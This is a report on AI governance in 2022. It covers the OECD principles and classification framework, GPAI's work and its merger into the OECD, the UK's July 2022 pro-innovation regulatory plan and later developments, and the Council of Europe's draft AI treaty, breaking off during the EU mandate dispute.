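# UK and international AI governance in 2022

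## Who was making AI policy in 2022, and what did the OECD and GPAI do?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2022 the technology already impressed those who followed it. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. Such models learn from very large amounts of text and produce content from a short prompt. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. Most people had not used either system. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was the first chatbot of this kind to reach a mass public. Nearly all of that year's official texts date from before its release.

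Researchers had argued for years about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual work people can do. They had also argued about the severe harm the most capable general-purpose systems could cause through misuse or loss of human control. Officials began calling that harm "frontier risk" only in 2023.

Governments could use soft law, national regulation or treaties. Soft law consists of principles, guidance or standards that governments expect states or firms to follow but that no court enforces. National regulation binds firms and public bodies within one country, and an authority can punish those who break it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and usually takes years to agree.

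The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, used soft law, which is not legally binding, as did the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that grew out of a Canadian and French initiative. The UK was planning to have its existing regulators apply six general principles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, was starting talks on a treaty. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed an AI Act, a binding EU law that would sort uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. EU governments and the European Parliament worked on the proposal throughout 2022.

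### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

Much of this activity drew on the ten AI principles that the OECD's members adopted in May 2019. Five are for the people and organisations that build or run AI systems, and cover benefit to people and the planet, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Under the other five, governments should invest in research, provide data and computing infrastructure, keep their rules friendly to innovation, prepare workers, and cooperate with each other.

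The principles are deliberately worded loosely. The safety principle says that systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, and should pose no "unreasonable safety risk", but it leaves readers to decide what counts as unreasonable. This loose wording probably helped the principles spread. According to the OECD, they became the basis for the G20's AI principles in June 2019. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) reproduces all ten word for word in an annex, and the UK also drew on them for its six principles.

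The OECD also supplied a definition, which its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) restated. An AI system is a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing "recommendations, predictions or other outcomes" for a given set of objectives. It perceives an environment through data, turns what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to propose outcomes. The OECD gives the example of a credit-scoring system, which takes in people's repayment histories and some rules from the bank, builds a statistical model of who repays, and produces a score used to help decide whether an applicant gets a loan.

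This definition covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning, so it includes a lot of ordinary software. It fits text generators less well. A story written by GPT-3 is neither a recommendation nor a prediction in the everyday sense, so it has to count as one of the "other outcomes". The OECD added "content" to the list when it revised the definition in November 2023.

### Sorting AI systems, and the trouble with GPT-3

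The OECD published its classification framework on 22 February 2022 to help officials decide what to look at when assessing a particular system, since principles this general do not tell them. More than 60 experts worked on it under three co-chairs, including Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The framework is a questionnaire in five parts, called "dimensions". The OECD tried it on four systems, including GPT-3 as a creative-writing tool.

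| Dimension | What the official asks | The OECD's answers for creative writing with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Who uses the system? Whom does it affect, and can they opt out? Which rights and areas of life could it touch? | Amateurs use it; it affects workers and consumers, who can opt out; possible effects on freedom of thought, equality, elections, jobs and education |
| Economic Context | Which sector and business function? Do essential services depend on it? How widespread and mature is it? | Information and communication; any function; no essential service; narrow deployment; a prototype in real conditions |
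| Data & Input | Where do the data come from, who holds rights in them, and how good are they? | Mostly English text and code from the internet; public and proprietary; very large and noisy |
| AI Model | Does the model rest on rules or data? Who controls it? Can users understand its outputs? | Statistical, generative and proprietary; how far users understand it depends on context |
| Task & Output | What does the system do, how independently, and can anyone evaluate the result? | Several tasks, among them interaction and personalisation; low autonomy; evaluation methods still open |

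Some of these answers look worse now than they did at the time, and a few were doubtful even then. The OECD marked the question about identifiable personal data as not applicable, although text from the open internet contains many personal details. It classed the model as deterministic, although GPT-3 normally picks its words partly at random.

The larger difficulty is that the classification depends on the choice of creative writing as GPT-3's use. The OECD knew that GPT-3 could in theory serve any sector, and advised treating a writing tool differently from one that gives medical advice. For the medical tool, the first two rows, People & Planet and Economic Context, would change almost completely, while the data and the model would stay the same. GPT-3 therefore gets a new classification for each use, and the underlying model has none of its own. Someone who wanted to assess the model before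 anyone had built on it could not use the framework to examine who might get hurt, because the OECD applies the two dimensions that cover this only to systems "in the field", meaning after deployment.

The experts thought generality was worth noting. They suggested judging it by considering together how large the dataset is, whether the model is universal or tailored to one customer, and whether the system combines several tasks. But they attached no consequence to high generality. The OECD applied the same logic to regulation, saying that risk depends strongly on the application and that officials should therefore sort applications into a few risk levels. This was a reasonable view of most AI on the market in early 2022, including credit scoring.

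Trials confirmed the framework's limits. In June 2021 the OECD received over 850 responses to an online survey in which people classified sample systems, but only 151 were complete. Respondents agreed more about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general ones, such as voice assistants, and they struggled with the technical questions. The OECD (2022) also posted preliminary findings from a smaller test with 38 people, in which 48 per cent of incomplete responses came from people who gave up on the framework and 10 per cent from people who gave up after reading rival frameworks. Two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the treatment assessor NICE, were nevertheless adapting the framework to help them triage new health technologies.

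### The OECD's other work that year

The OECD planned to build on the framework with a risk assessment method, a common format for reporting AI incidents, and a global tracker to collect them. The tracker would include both actual harms and near misses, so that officials could check their risk categories against real events. The OECD and GPAI also wrote a report on measuring the environmental effects of AI and the computing behind it.

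The main institutional change in 2022 was the OECD's new Working Party on AI Governance, a standing committee for member governments under their existing committee on digital policy.

In December, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the OECD's digital ministers met on Gran Canaria and adopted a Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future, which covered digital policy in general. On 13 December the organisation's business and civil society advisers ran a separate roundtable session on AI. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it as a chance to "share perspectives" on the growing use of AI across borders.

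### How GPAI was meant to work

GPAI started in June 2020 with fourteen countries and the EU as founding members. It was supposed to run practical projects, which the OECD did not do. Its rules excluded "high-level AI norms or policy" and national defence from its work, and membership created no legal obligations.

Governments sat on GPAI's Council, which met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level. The experts came from universities, firms, trade unions and civil society, and served as individuals. They sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A steering committee of six government representatives and six experts connected the Council with the experts. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts' work. The OECD hosted the secretariat, but every GPAI publication had to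 carry a notice that GPAI was a separate body whose opinions were not the OECD's.

A GPAI project began as a proposal from a working group. The steering committee included it in a yearly work plan, the Council approved the plan, and the experts did the work and took sole responsibility for the result. Ministers had to welcome and discuss the result, but governments did not have to act on it.

One result was the data justice project, which examined what fairness to groups would require. Data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, but AI systems often make predictions about people as members of groups. A group can suffer from how data represent it, or from being left out, without any breach of an individual's privacy. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, took part with the British government's Office for AI. Twelve "policy pilot partners"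 in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania consulted people locally and each wrote a report.

The data justice work produced guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities, a literature review, a collection of cases, and later a ten-page policy brief and two short primers. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts wrote ahead of the 2022 summit, calls the exercise, perhaps rightly, one of the widest and deepest surveys of data justice to date. The next planned step was an "awareness campaign" in early 2023 to tell GPAI's own member governments about it.

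The annual report also gave the experts their chance to tell ministers what was coming. They picked out three areas:

- privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it
- foundation models, the large general models of which GPT-3 was an example
- AI in manufacturing, together with augmented and virtual reality and related tools

The experts warned that foundation models had impressive capabilities but were "very opaque" and "weakly controllable", and could be used for misinformation campaigns and criminal fraud. Companies did most of the research, because few others could afford the computing power. The experts also worried that AI was advancing faster than regulation. EU data protection law had taken about seven years from proposal to application, and in a similar span AI had gone from doing narrow, repetitive tasks to writing code and winning art competitions.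 The experts' proposals were modest, and in ten of their twelve formal recommendations to governments they asked members to "consider" something. They wanted more flexible governance, starting with a project on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

### The Tokyo summit and the money problem

GPAI's ministers met in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2022), 24 countries and the EU took part and adopted GPAI's first ministers' declaration. In its 13 short paragraphs, the ministers reaffirmed the OECD principles, opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI, and welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye as new members. They gave half a paragraph to the experts' warnings, in which they "take note" of recommendations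 on AI trends, a diplomatic phrase that carries no commitment, and name none of the trends.

GPAI's Tokyo declaration (2022) lists Japan as lead chair for 2023 and India as incoming chair, so India's turn to lead came in 2024. Press reports disagreed about who took the chair at Tokyo.

In the seventh paragraph, the ministers welcomed "further engagement from Members to finance the functioning of GPAI", including its secretariat, and mentioned a "proposed pooled fund" for projects. After two and a half years, GPAI still had no shared project budget. Members were expected to pay for the secretariat in equal shares, but the contributions were voluntary. Projects depended on whatever a government or other sponsor chose to give, case by case. The UK, for example, paid for a catalogue of data for work on net zero emissions. This arrangement suited projects that a particular government already wanted,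 but it did little for a subject like foundation models, which no member had taken up.

GPAI's own experts seem to have doubted that governments were listening to them. In the annual report they made a stronger connection with member governments their "overarching priority" for 2023, and their outgoing chair, Joanna Shields, asked members to trust the experts more and turn research into practical action. InfoCom Research (情報通信総合研究所, 2023) told Japan's economy ministry that GPAI's output in its third year was rich in both quality and quantity, but this was praise for the reports, while the experts were concerned with what happened to them afterwards. Singapore did join in demonstrations of privacy technology, and four members field-tested a website that helps small firms adopt AI. These projects were useful on a small scale, but they fell some way short of shaping how countries govern AI.

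### Into the OECD

GPAI's loose finances and its reliance on the OECD to host its secretariat caused problems within a year. The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed, so members extended it by six months. According to the concept note for the reform (GPAI, 2024), a working group of 18 members then proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep the GPAI name. The members chose the merger in March 2024 and announced it in New Delhi that July.

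All OECD and GPAI members now take part on an equal footing, and their two groups of experts have merged. In 2022 experts were responsible for the GPAI reports they wrote. Now, more importantly, a plenary of member governments must approve by consensus anything that carries the GPAI name. Approved reports therefore have government backing, which the experts had been asking for, but a single government that objects can hold a report up.

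The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* reports that GPAI in 2026 has 46 member countries plus the EU and more than 500 experts, and that new members pay €20,000 a year. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the latest to join, in February 2026. At the Council meeting in New Delhi that month, ministers spoke of GPAI's "growing relevance and influence", and the co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026) cites the countries wanting to join as evidence. This shows that membership is attractive, but not that it changes how members govern AI. GPAI's work has changed since 2022 and now includes analysis of AI agents, live data on computing capacity, and a framework through which AI developers report on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process.

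## What did the UK propose in July 2022?

On 18 July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) presented the British government's plan for AI to Parliament as Command Paper 728, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (DCMS, 2022). Existing regulators would apply six general principles, each in its own field, and there would be no AI law or AI regulator. The plan built on the OECD's principles, and the government hoped it would make the UK the best place in the world to start an AI company. The 19-page paper left much undecided. DCMS took comments until 26 September and promised the details in a White Paper, the document in which a British government normally sets out a policy before it acts or legislates.

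### Where the plan came from

In 2018 the UK government agreed with the House of Lords that blanket regulation of AI was "inappropriate" for the time being. It thought each sector's own regulator could best judge what its field needed. The government defended this position in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, giving three reasons. First, AI often causes harms that existed before it, such as the unfair treatment of a loan applicant, so the part due to AI can't be clearly separated. Second, the details have to be settled for each use anyway. Third, regulators had already started work and could respond sooner than a government that first had to agree on rules suited to every sector.

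But officials admitted that the arrangement was under strain. Regulators could issue contradictory requirements, and their mandates overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. Data protection law might come to define the whole subject, although many AI systems use no personal data. The government therefore said it would test the 2018 position and consider three options:

- remove existing rules that created unnecessary barriers to innovation
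- keep the sector-based approach and let regulators work flexibly within their remits
- add principles or rules specific to AI that apply across sectors

DCMS took something from each. It left the regulators in charge and gave them cross-sector principles but no cross-sector rules. The government put the cuts to existing rules in a separate Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced the same day. The accompanying government press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, put the savings to business at about £1 billion.

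The strategy had promised the White Paper for early 2022. In *UK Government sets out proposals for a new AI Rulebook* (CMS, 2022), the law firm CMS noted that the deadline had passed in March and described Command Paper 728 as a stepping stone. The government now planned to publish the White Paper in late 2022. Boris Johnson had announced his resignation as prime minister eleven days before the Command Paper came out. Liz Truss succeeded him in September, and Rishi Sunak succeeded her in October. Sunak moved digital policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, and the White Paper appeared on 29 March. The changes of prime minister probably explain why the government missed the second deadline, but it had missed the first months before Johnson resigned.

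### How the plan was meant to work

DCMS wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, whose effects depend heavily on where people use them. For example, a mistake by image recognition software matters far more when it is looking for tumours than when it is sorting holiday photographs.

DCMS described AI by two characteristics, adaptiveness and autonomy, without giving a definition. A system is adaptive if it has learned from data how to do its task, instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Its logic can then be very hard to explain, and it may repeat errors in the data. A system is autonomous if it can act without a person intending or controlling each decision, as a self-driving car does, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. The plan covered systems with both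 characteristics, and each regulator would write a more exact definition for its own field. This is narrower than the OECD's definition, which includes a credit-scoring system that follows hand-written rules. DCMS's description excludes that system because it has not learned from data and so is not adaptive.

The European Commission had put a single, fairly fixed definition into its proposed AI Act, which grew out of EU product safety law. DCMS accepted that such a definition helps when many countries have to harmonise their rules, but thought it too coarse to capture the many ways people use AI and feared it would hinder innovation. It also decided against leaving AI wholly undefined, since courts might then settle the meaning case by case and differently in each sector. The compromise does not fully solve this problem, because two regulators can still define AI differently. CMS pointed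 out that British law already contained a definition of AI that applied across sectors, in the 2021 rules on which company acquisitions must be reported to the government.

DCMS also rejected a central list of risks. It argued that a list would produce unnecessary regulation, because similar applications can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. The list could also quickly go out of date, and whoever wrote it would lack regulators' knowledge of their own fields. These are decent arguments, although the Commission had partly addressed the concern about going out of date by proposing a power to add high-risk uses to its list within eight broad areas. The press release also exaggerated the contrast with the EU by describing it as handing AI to "a central regulatory body", when the Commission's proposal left most enforcement to national authorities.

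The six principles, with what DCMS expected of each, were:

- Ensure that AI is used safely. Every regulator should assess how likely AI is to endanger people in its field, and ask for no more than the actual risk justifies.
- Ensure that AI is technically secure and functions as designed. Systems should reliably do what their makers claim, and the data behind them should be relevant and representative.
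- Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable. Regulators might require information about a system's purpose, data and logic. In some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal, they might ban decisions that nobody can explain.
- Embed considerations of fairness into AI. Decisions with a large effect on people, for example about insurance or jobs, should be justifiable and not arbitrary.
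- Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance. An identifiable person or company must always be accountable for what a system does.
- Clarify routes to redress or contestability. People should still be able to challenge an outcome when AI helped to produce it.

DCMS qualified most of these principles. Regulators were to decide what fairness meant in their field and in which contexts it was relevant. The principle on technical security covered reliability under "conditions of normal use", whereas the OECD's safety principle also covers foreseeable misuse.

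A regulator would first identify the risks in its field and work out what each principle meant there. It would then decide whether, when and how firms had to show that they had taken the principle into account. DCMS wanted regulators to try guidance, voluntary measures or a regulatory sandbox before stricter measures. A regulator could still enforce the laws it already had, but the principles gave it no new powers because they were non-statutory, meaning that they were not backed by an Act of Parliament. The press release described principles that regulators "must apply", but they had no legal duty to do so.

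The attraction of this arrangement was that the government can rewrite guidance much faster than it can amend an Act. DCMS did not rule out legislation to coordinate regulators or update their powers, but it expected to create new powers for particular risks only where a law was "the only viable option to address a high-impact risk".

### The start-up example

DCMS illustrated the plan with an imaginary company that has built a customer service platform on a large language model. The company wants to expand into legal and financial advice, and perhaps medical advice. It has the technical skill but holds back because it does not know which rules apply and assumes that compliance will be expensive. DCMS wrote that under the plan, regulators would tell the company what they expected of it, jointly or at least in a coordinated way, and the company could spend less on lawyers and more on its product.

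DCMS did not say which regulators these would be. Financial advice is the simplest case, because a firm that recommends particular investments to a customer needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) whether a person or a program makes the recommendation. For medical advice, the answer depends on what the product is for. Software intended to diagnose or guide treatment can count as a medical device and so fall under the medicines regulator, the MHRA, but a service that offers only general health information may not. Legal advice is the least covered. In England and Wales anyone may give general legal advice, because the law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised lawyers. The Solicitors Regulation Authority oversees solicitors and their firms, so a technology company that employs no solicitors could give legal advice without having a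 legal regulator.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would enforce data protection law across all three markets, and general consumer and equality law would also apply. The start-up would deal with at least three regulators, each with its own interpretation of "fairness" and "transparency", and might have no sector regulator for the legal part of its business. The clarity that DCMS promised the company depended on guidance that the regulators had not yet written in July 2022.

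It is less clear how the proposals would apply to the company that made the underlying model. DCMS named GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA as examples of such models. It wrote that the principles would apply to anyone in the AI lifecycle whose activities create a risk that regulators think needs managing. That wording includes the model's developer, but each regulator can act only within its remit, and no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models. Data protection law covers the use of personal data to train AI, so the ICO could ask whether a developer had handled people's details lawfully, but not whether the model gave sound advice about medicines.

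The obligations would therefore fall mainly on the start-up, which might have to explain what data the model was trained on when only the developer knew. The start-up would have to get that information by contract, if the developer was willing to provide it. DCMS had elsewhere listed three problems with language models: privacy risks from their training data, harmful language and the repetition of biases. All three can originate in the model before any start-up builds on it, so it was odd that the plan said little about that stage. The OECD's classification framework also said little about it.

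### Objections and replies

Business groups mostly liked the paper. In *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (techUK, 2022), the trade association techUK welcomed the paper's attention to context and its promise not to duplicate existing rules. techUK urged the government to finish the White Paper, because companies wanted certainty and were already adapting to other countries' proposals.

Others doubted that the regulators could do the job, and DCMS had partly acknowledged the problem in its own paper. The ICO can fine organisations that break data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine those that break equality law, such as an employer whose recruitment software discriminates against applicants. Regulators' skills also varied. On the day the paper came out, the Alan Turing Institute published a study that, according to CMS's summary, found regulators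 insufficiently ready and in need of shared capacity. In a response published in September, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2022) stressed that regulators need suitable tools to intervene against the most harmful practices.

The government replied that it might update some regulators' powers but saw no need to make them equal. It would consider pooling expertise between regulators and borrowing staff from industry and universities. The paper offered regulators no new money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had asked for more in a December 2021 report. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *Improving artificial intelligence governance in the UK*, it wanted extra funding and wider powers for regulators, and formal structures for sharing staff and intelligence.

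The government also had to decide who would deal with problems that belonged to no single regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in *Regulate to innovate* (2021) that regulators must treat the general properties of AI consistently while taking account of what is particular to each use. The government's main means of coordination was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. The CMA thought such forums useful for catching harms that fall between regulators' priorities. But neither the MHRA nor the Solicitors Regulation Authority belonged to it, so the forum would have been only partly useful to DCMS's own start-up. The law firm Cooley noted in *UK's New Pro-Innovation Approach To Regulating AI* (2022) that the paper did not list the national product safety regulator, although safety was one of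 the six principles. DCMS promised to look for gaps and to consider whether it needed new institutions to oversee the whole system.

The sharpest criticism came from the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online. In *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper* (Open Rights Group, 2022), it argued that regulators need a basis in law to justify and enforce what they do. DCMS had said the principles were not meant to create "an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". Someone rejected for a job by an algorithm would gain no new rights and might lose some, because the data bill introduced the same day would narrow the existing safeguards against fully automated decisions. The group also pointed out that the fairness principle omitted the OECD's references to human rights, democratic values and the rule of law.

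DCMS defended its approach by arguing that existing law still applied and that AI was changing too fast for rigid requirements. The speed of change is a reason to keep technical rules out of an Act, but it is a less convincing reason to deny people a right to challenge a decision, since that right need not change when the technology does. The Open Rights Group overreached in places. For instance, it argued that people can always explain what computers do because computers are deterministic, but being able to repeat a calculation with billions of numbers does not explain why an applicant was rejected.

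Some lawyers suspected that the proposals would matter less than either side thought. A British company that sells AI in the EU has to meet EU rules regardless of UK policy. CMS expected many firms to build to the EU standard, as they had with data protection, and Cooley warned that design choices that suit one regime can be hard to undo under another. The Open Rights Group feared that firms would invest in systems that were legal in Britain and then find them illegal abroad. The government's answer was to press for compatible rules through international bodies and technical standards. Cooley saw some merit in the British position, because exporters would not have to meet a second set of statutory controls if the UK added none.

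### What became of the framework

The White Paper of March 2023 kept the design but merged the principles on safe use and technical security, leaving five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Its larger additions addressed some of the critics' objections. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) describes a framework with two main elements, the principles and a set of new central functions. The government would use these functions to monitor risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate. The government also said it expected to eventually place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. This would have partly met the Open Rights Group's objection, but no government has introduced the duty.

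The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the plan would leave AI "only partially regulated", according to Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* (2023). Viscount Camrose, then a minister, later conceded to a UK parliamentary committee that the White Paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety.

The earlier complaints about regulators have persisted. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee questioned several of them about their powers and resources. Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, that none was dedicated to it, and that they needed more funding and closer cooperation.

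Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Peers were still asking about the promised law in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Taylor of Warwick noted that the latest King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill, and Lord Holmes of Richmond attacked a "wait-and-see" approach. Lord Harper, who had served in the Conservative government that set out the principles, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt them. Lord Young of Acton strongly opposed more regulation of a growing industry.

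Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It called for an AI law covering the whole supply chain, including the developers that the 2022 plan largely left out, and for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, much as its predecessors had in 2018.

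As of early December 2026, the UK has no AI statute. The nearest thing is a clause the government proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. He wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain legislates, and plans to seek that agreement through the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. An AI bill still has no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

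Ministers have changed their reasons more than their policy. In 2022 DCMS feared that rigid rules would stifle British start-ups. On 7 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

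## What did the Council of Europe negotiate, and why was it delayed?

DCMS did not want its principles to give individuals an extensive new set of rights, while British officials were taking part in talks on a Council of Europe treaty that would have come close to doing so. The Council of Europe, which also produced the European Convention on Human Rights, had a draft ready within three months of the first negotiating meeting. The talks then slowed because the European Union, whose 27 member states all belong to the Council of Europe, was not ready to negotiate.

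### From a study to a draft treaty

The Council of Europe's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to find out whether a treaty on AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI delivered its final document on 3 December 2021. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), CAHAI wanted states to classify AI systems as low, high or unacceptable risk and to ban the unacceptable ones. It drew attention to mass surveillance and to social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour to decide whether they can use essential services. It left more specific problems, such as deepfakes, to other agreements.

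CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met from 4 to 6 April 2022. Its chair was Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to "proceed speedily" with a binding treaty that states outside Europe could also join. The CAI had until 15 November 2023 to draft it.

Schneider's proposed text, the "zero draft", has the same date as the ministers' instruction. The word "framework" is in square brackets in its title because the ministers had left open whether they wanted a convention or a framework convention. A framework convention is also binding, but it sets general obligations and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements.

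The CAI first discussed the draft on 21–23 September. It had planned to continue on 23–25 November but moved that meeting to 11–13 January 2023.

The Council of Europe marked the draft "restricted", but Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published a copy. The CAI itself allowed governments to share only a general outline.

### What the zero draft required

The treaty would have affected companies and public bodies only through national law. Under Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), each state would apply the treaty to the design, development and use of AI by public and private bodies. The draft excluded AI for national defence, which the Council's founding statute puts outside the organisation's remit. It did not exempt national security, which includes the work of intelligence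 agencies.

Article 5 contained ten general duties. Many, such as those on equality, privacy, transparency and safety, resembled the OECD's principles and were often worded just as loosely. For instance, states had to ensure that "adequate" safety requirements were in place. A more demanding duty required states to maintain a continuous chain of legal liability for unlawful harm, from a system's design to its retirement, and to give people a way to obtain redress.

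The rights in Article 7 were more specific. For example, if an employer's software rejected a job applicant, the employer would have to tell the applicant that AI had made or substantially informed the decision, and the applicant could have a person review it. Where appropriate, the applicant would also get a plain-language explanation with enough information to challenge the result. Anyone talking to a chatbot would have the right to know that it was not human.

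National law would determine the grounds on which people could use these rights. Article 8 also let states restrict them, where necessary and proportionate, for reasons including national security, crime prevention and the country's economic well-being. So two states could both comply and still give the rejected applicant quite different protection.

Under Articles 11 and 12, each state would adopt a method for judging how far particular uses of AI threatened human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers and users of a system that posed a "significant" risk would have to reduce the risk and record what they did. Article 13 required states to be able to impose a moratorium or a ban where the risk was "unacceptable". The authorities could do so only if they had objective grounds and found that no other measure would work, and the ban could be lifted after an independent review if the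 risk later fell.

Article 14 banned some practices outright:

- use of AI by public authorities with biometrics, such as fingerprints or images of faces, to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions
- social scoring for access to essential services, if it penalised people in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to their behaviour
- other uses by public authorities that conflict with democratic values, have no legitimate aim and are unnecessary in a democratic society

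The first of these bans was broad and had no exceptions. Read literally, it would have stopped the police from using AI to match a fingerprint from a crime scene. By contrast, the European Commission's proposed AI Act banned only live, remote biometric identification by police in public places, and it allowed exceptions even there. The CAI's chair and secretariat may have seen their own wording as provisional. In September they described these practices as "potentially prohibited", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), although the draft's wording was "shall be banned".

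Under Article 18, every state would need independent supervisors to check that developers and users complied with the rules on risk. The UK could have given this job to its existing regulators. But the article also required states to provide enough money and trained staff, and DCMS had offered its regulators no new money.

### The missing assessment method

Articles 11 to 13 depended on an appendix that was supposed to contain a model for assessing risk, but the appendix contained only the words "Under development" below its heading. Nobody could yet tell which systems would count as a significant or unacceptable risk, and therefore which companies would have obligations under Article 12.

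In September the CAI heard an outline of the method from its secretariat and its consultant David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute. They called it HUDERIA, an abbreviation for a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. It had five parts:

1. Examine the context: how close the system is to an actual decision, which rights it could affect, whether the sector is a sensitive one, and what other risk factors there are.
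2. Involve the people and organisations with a stake in the system.
3. Assess the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
4. Plan how to reduce the harm.
5. Repeat the work as circumstances change.

HUDERIA was a general model from which national authorities would develop their own tools. Leslie and the secretariat assumed that each country knew its own circumstances best. This made the method easier for governments to accept, but made two countries less likely to reach the same verdict on the same system.

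The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation with observer status, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* that the CAI had decided at its January 2023 meeting to keep HUDERIA outside the treaty and discuss it last. Businesses had feared that a binding method would conflict with the AI Act. Several governments complained that it was unclear who would carry out the assessments, and Slovakia thought making them compulsory for private companies would be a problem. The CAI adopted HUDERIA as non-binding guidance in November 2024.

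### Why EU states could only ask questions

On 18 August 2022, about five weeks before the first reading, the European Commission asked for permission to negotiate on behalf of the EU. It relied on Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU exclusive competence (meaning that only the EU, not its member states, can act) to conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

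The EU's Court of Justice had applied this rule to agreements in areas that EU law already largely covers. It had also held that foreseeable changes in EU law count when deciding whether the rule applies. The European Commission pointed to existing EU law on product safety, services, discrimination and data protection, and above all to its proposed AI Act, which overlapped heavily with the zero draft.

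Part of this argument therefore rested on a law that the EU had not yet passed. But the ban on biometrics shows that the practical concern was real. EU governments were negotiating exceptions to a much narrower ban in Brussels, so accepting the broad ban in Strasbourg could have left them with conflicting obligations. Article 19 of the zero draft would have let EU states follow EU rules in their dealings with each other, but only if this did not undermine the treaty's purpose.

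The Commission still had no mandate when the CAI met on 21 September. The EU's delegation said it strongly supported the treaty, but that neither the Commission nor any EU state could take an official position on the text until EU governments had agreed on a mandate, though they could ask questions. As a result, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members could not officially say what they would accept. The CAI still went through the preamble and the first four chapters, and Schneider invited mostly general questions.

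At the end of the meeting, several delegations asked to postpone the November session by a few weeks. The reasons the Council of Europe recorded included clashes with other events and many delegations' need to coordinate their positions at home. The EU was probably the main cause of the delay, but not the only one.

Human rights groups were disappointed. Global Partners Digital, which observed the talks, argued in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) that countries outside the EU would have to wait longer for binding rules, since the AI Act would protect their citizens only incidentally. It also thought the treaty might protect human rights better than the AI Act, which critics considered too focused on the market. Gregor Strojin, the CAI's vice-chair, had warned that harmful practices would "entrench themselves further" until binding rules applied.

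### The argument over the mandate

Meanwhile, EU governments disagreed about how much to let the Commission do. They decide such questions in the Council of the European Union, an EU institution separate from the Council of Europe. The Czech government, which chaired the EU Council, circulated two versions of the mandate in October.

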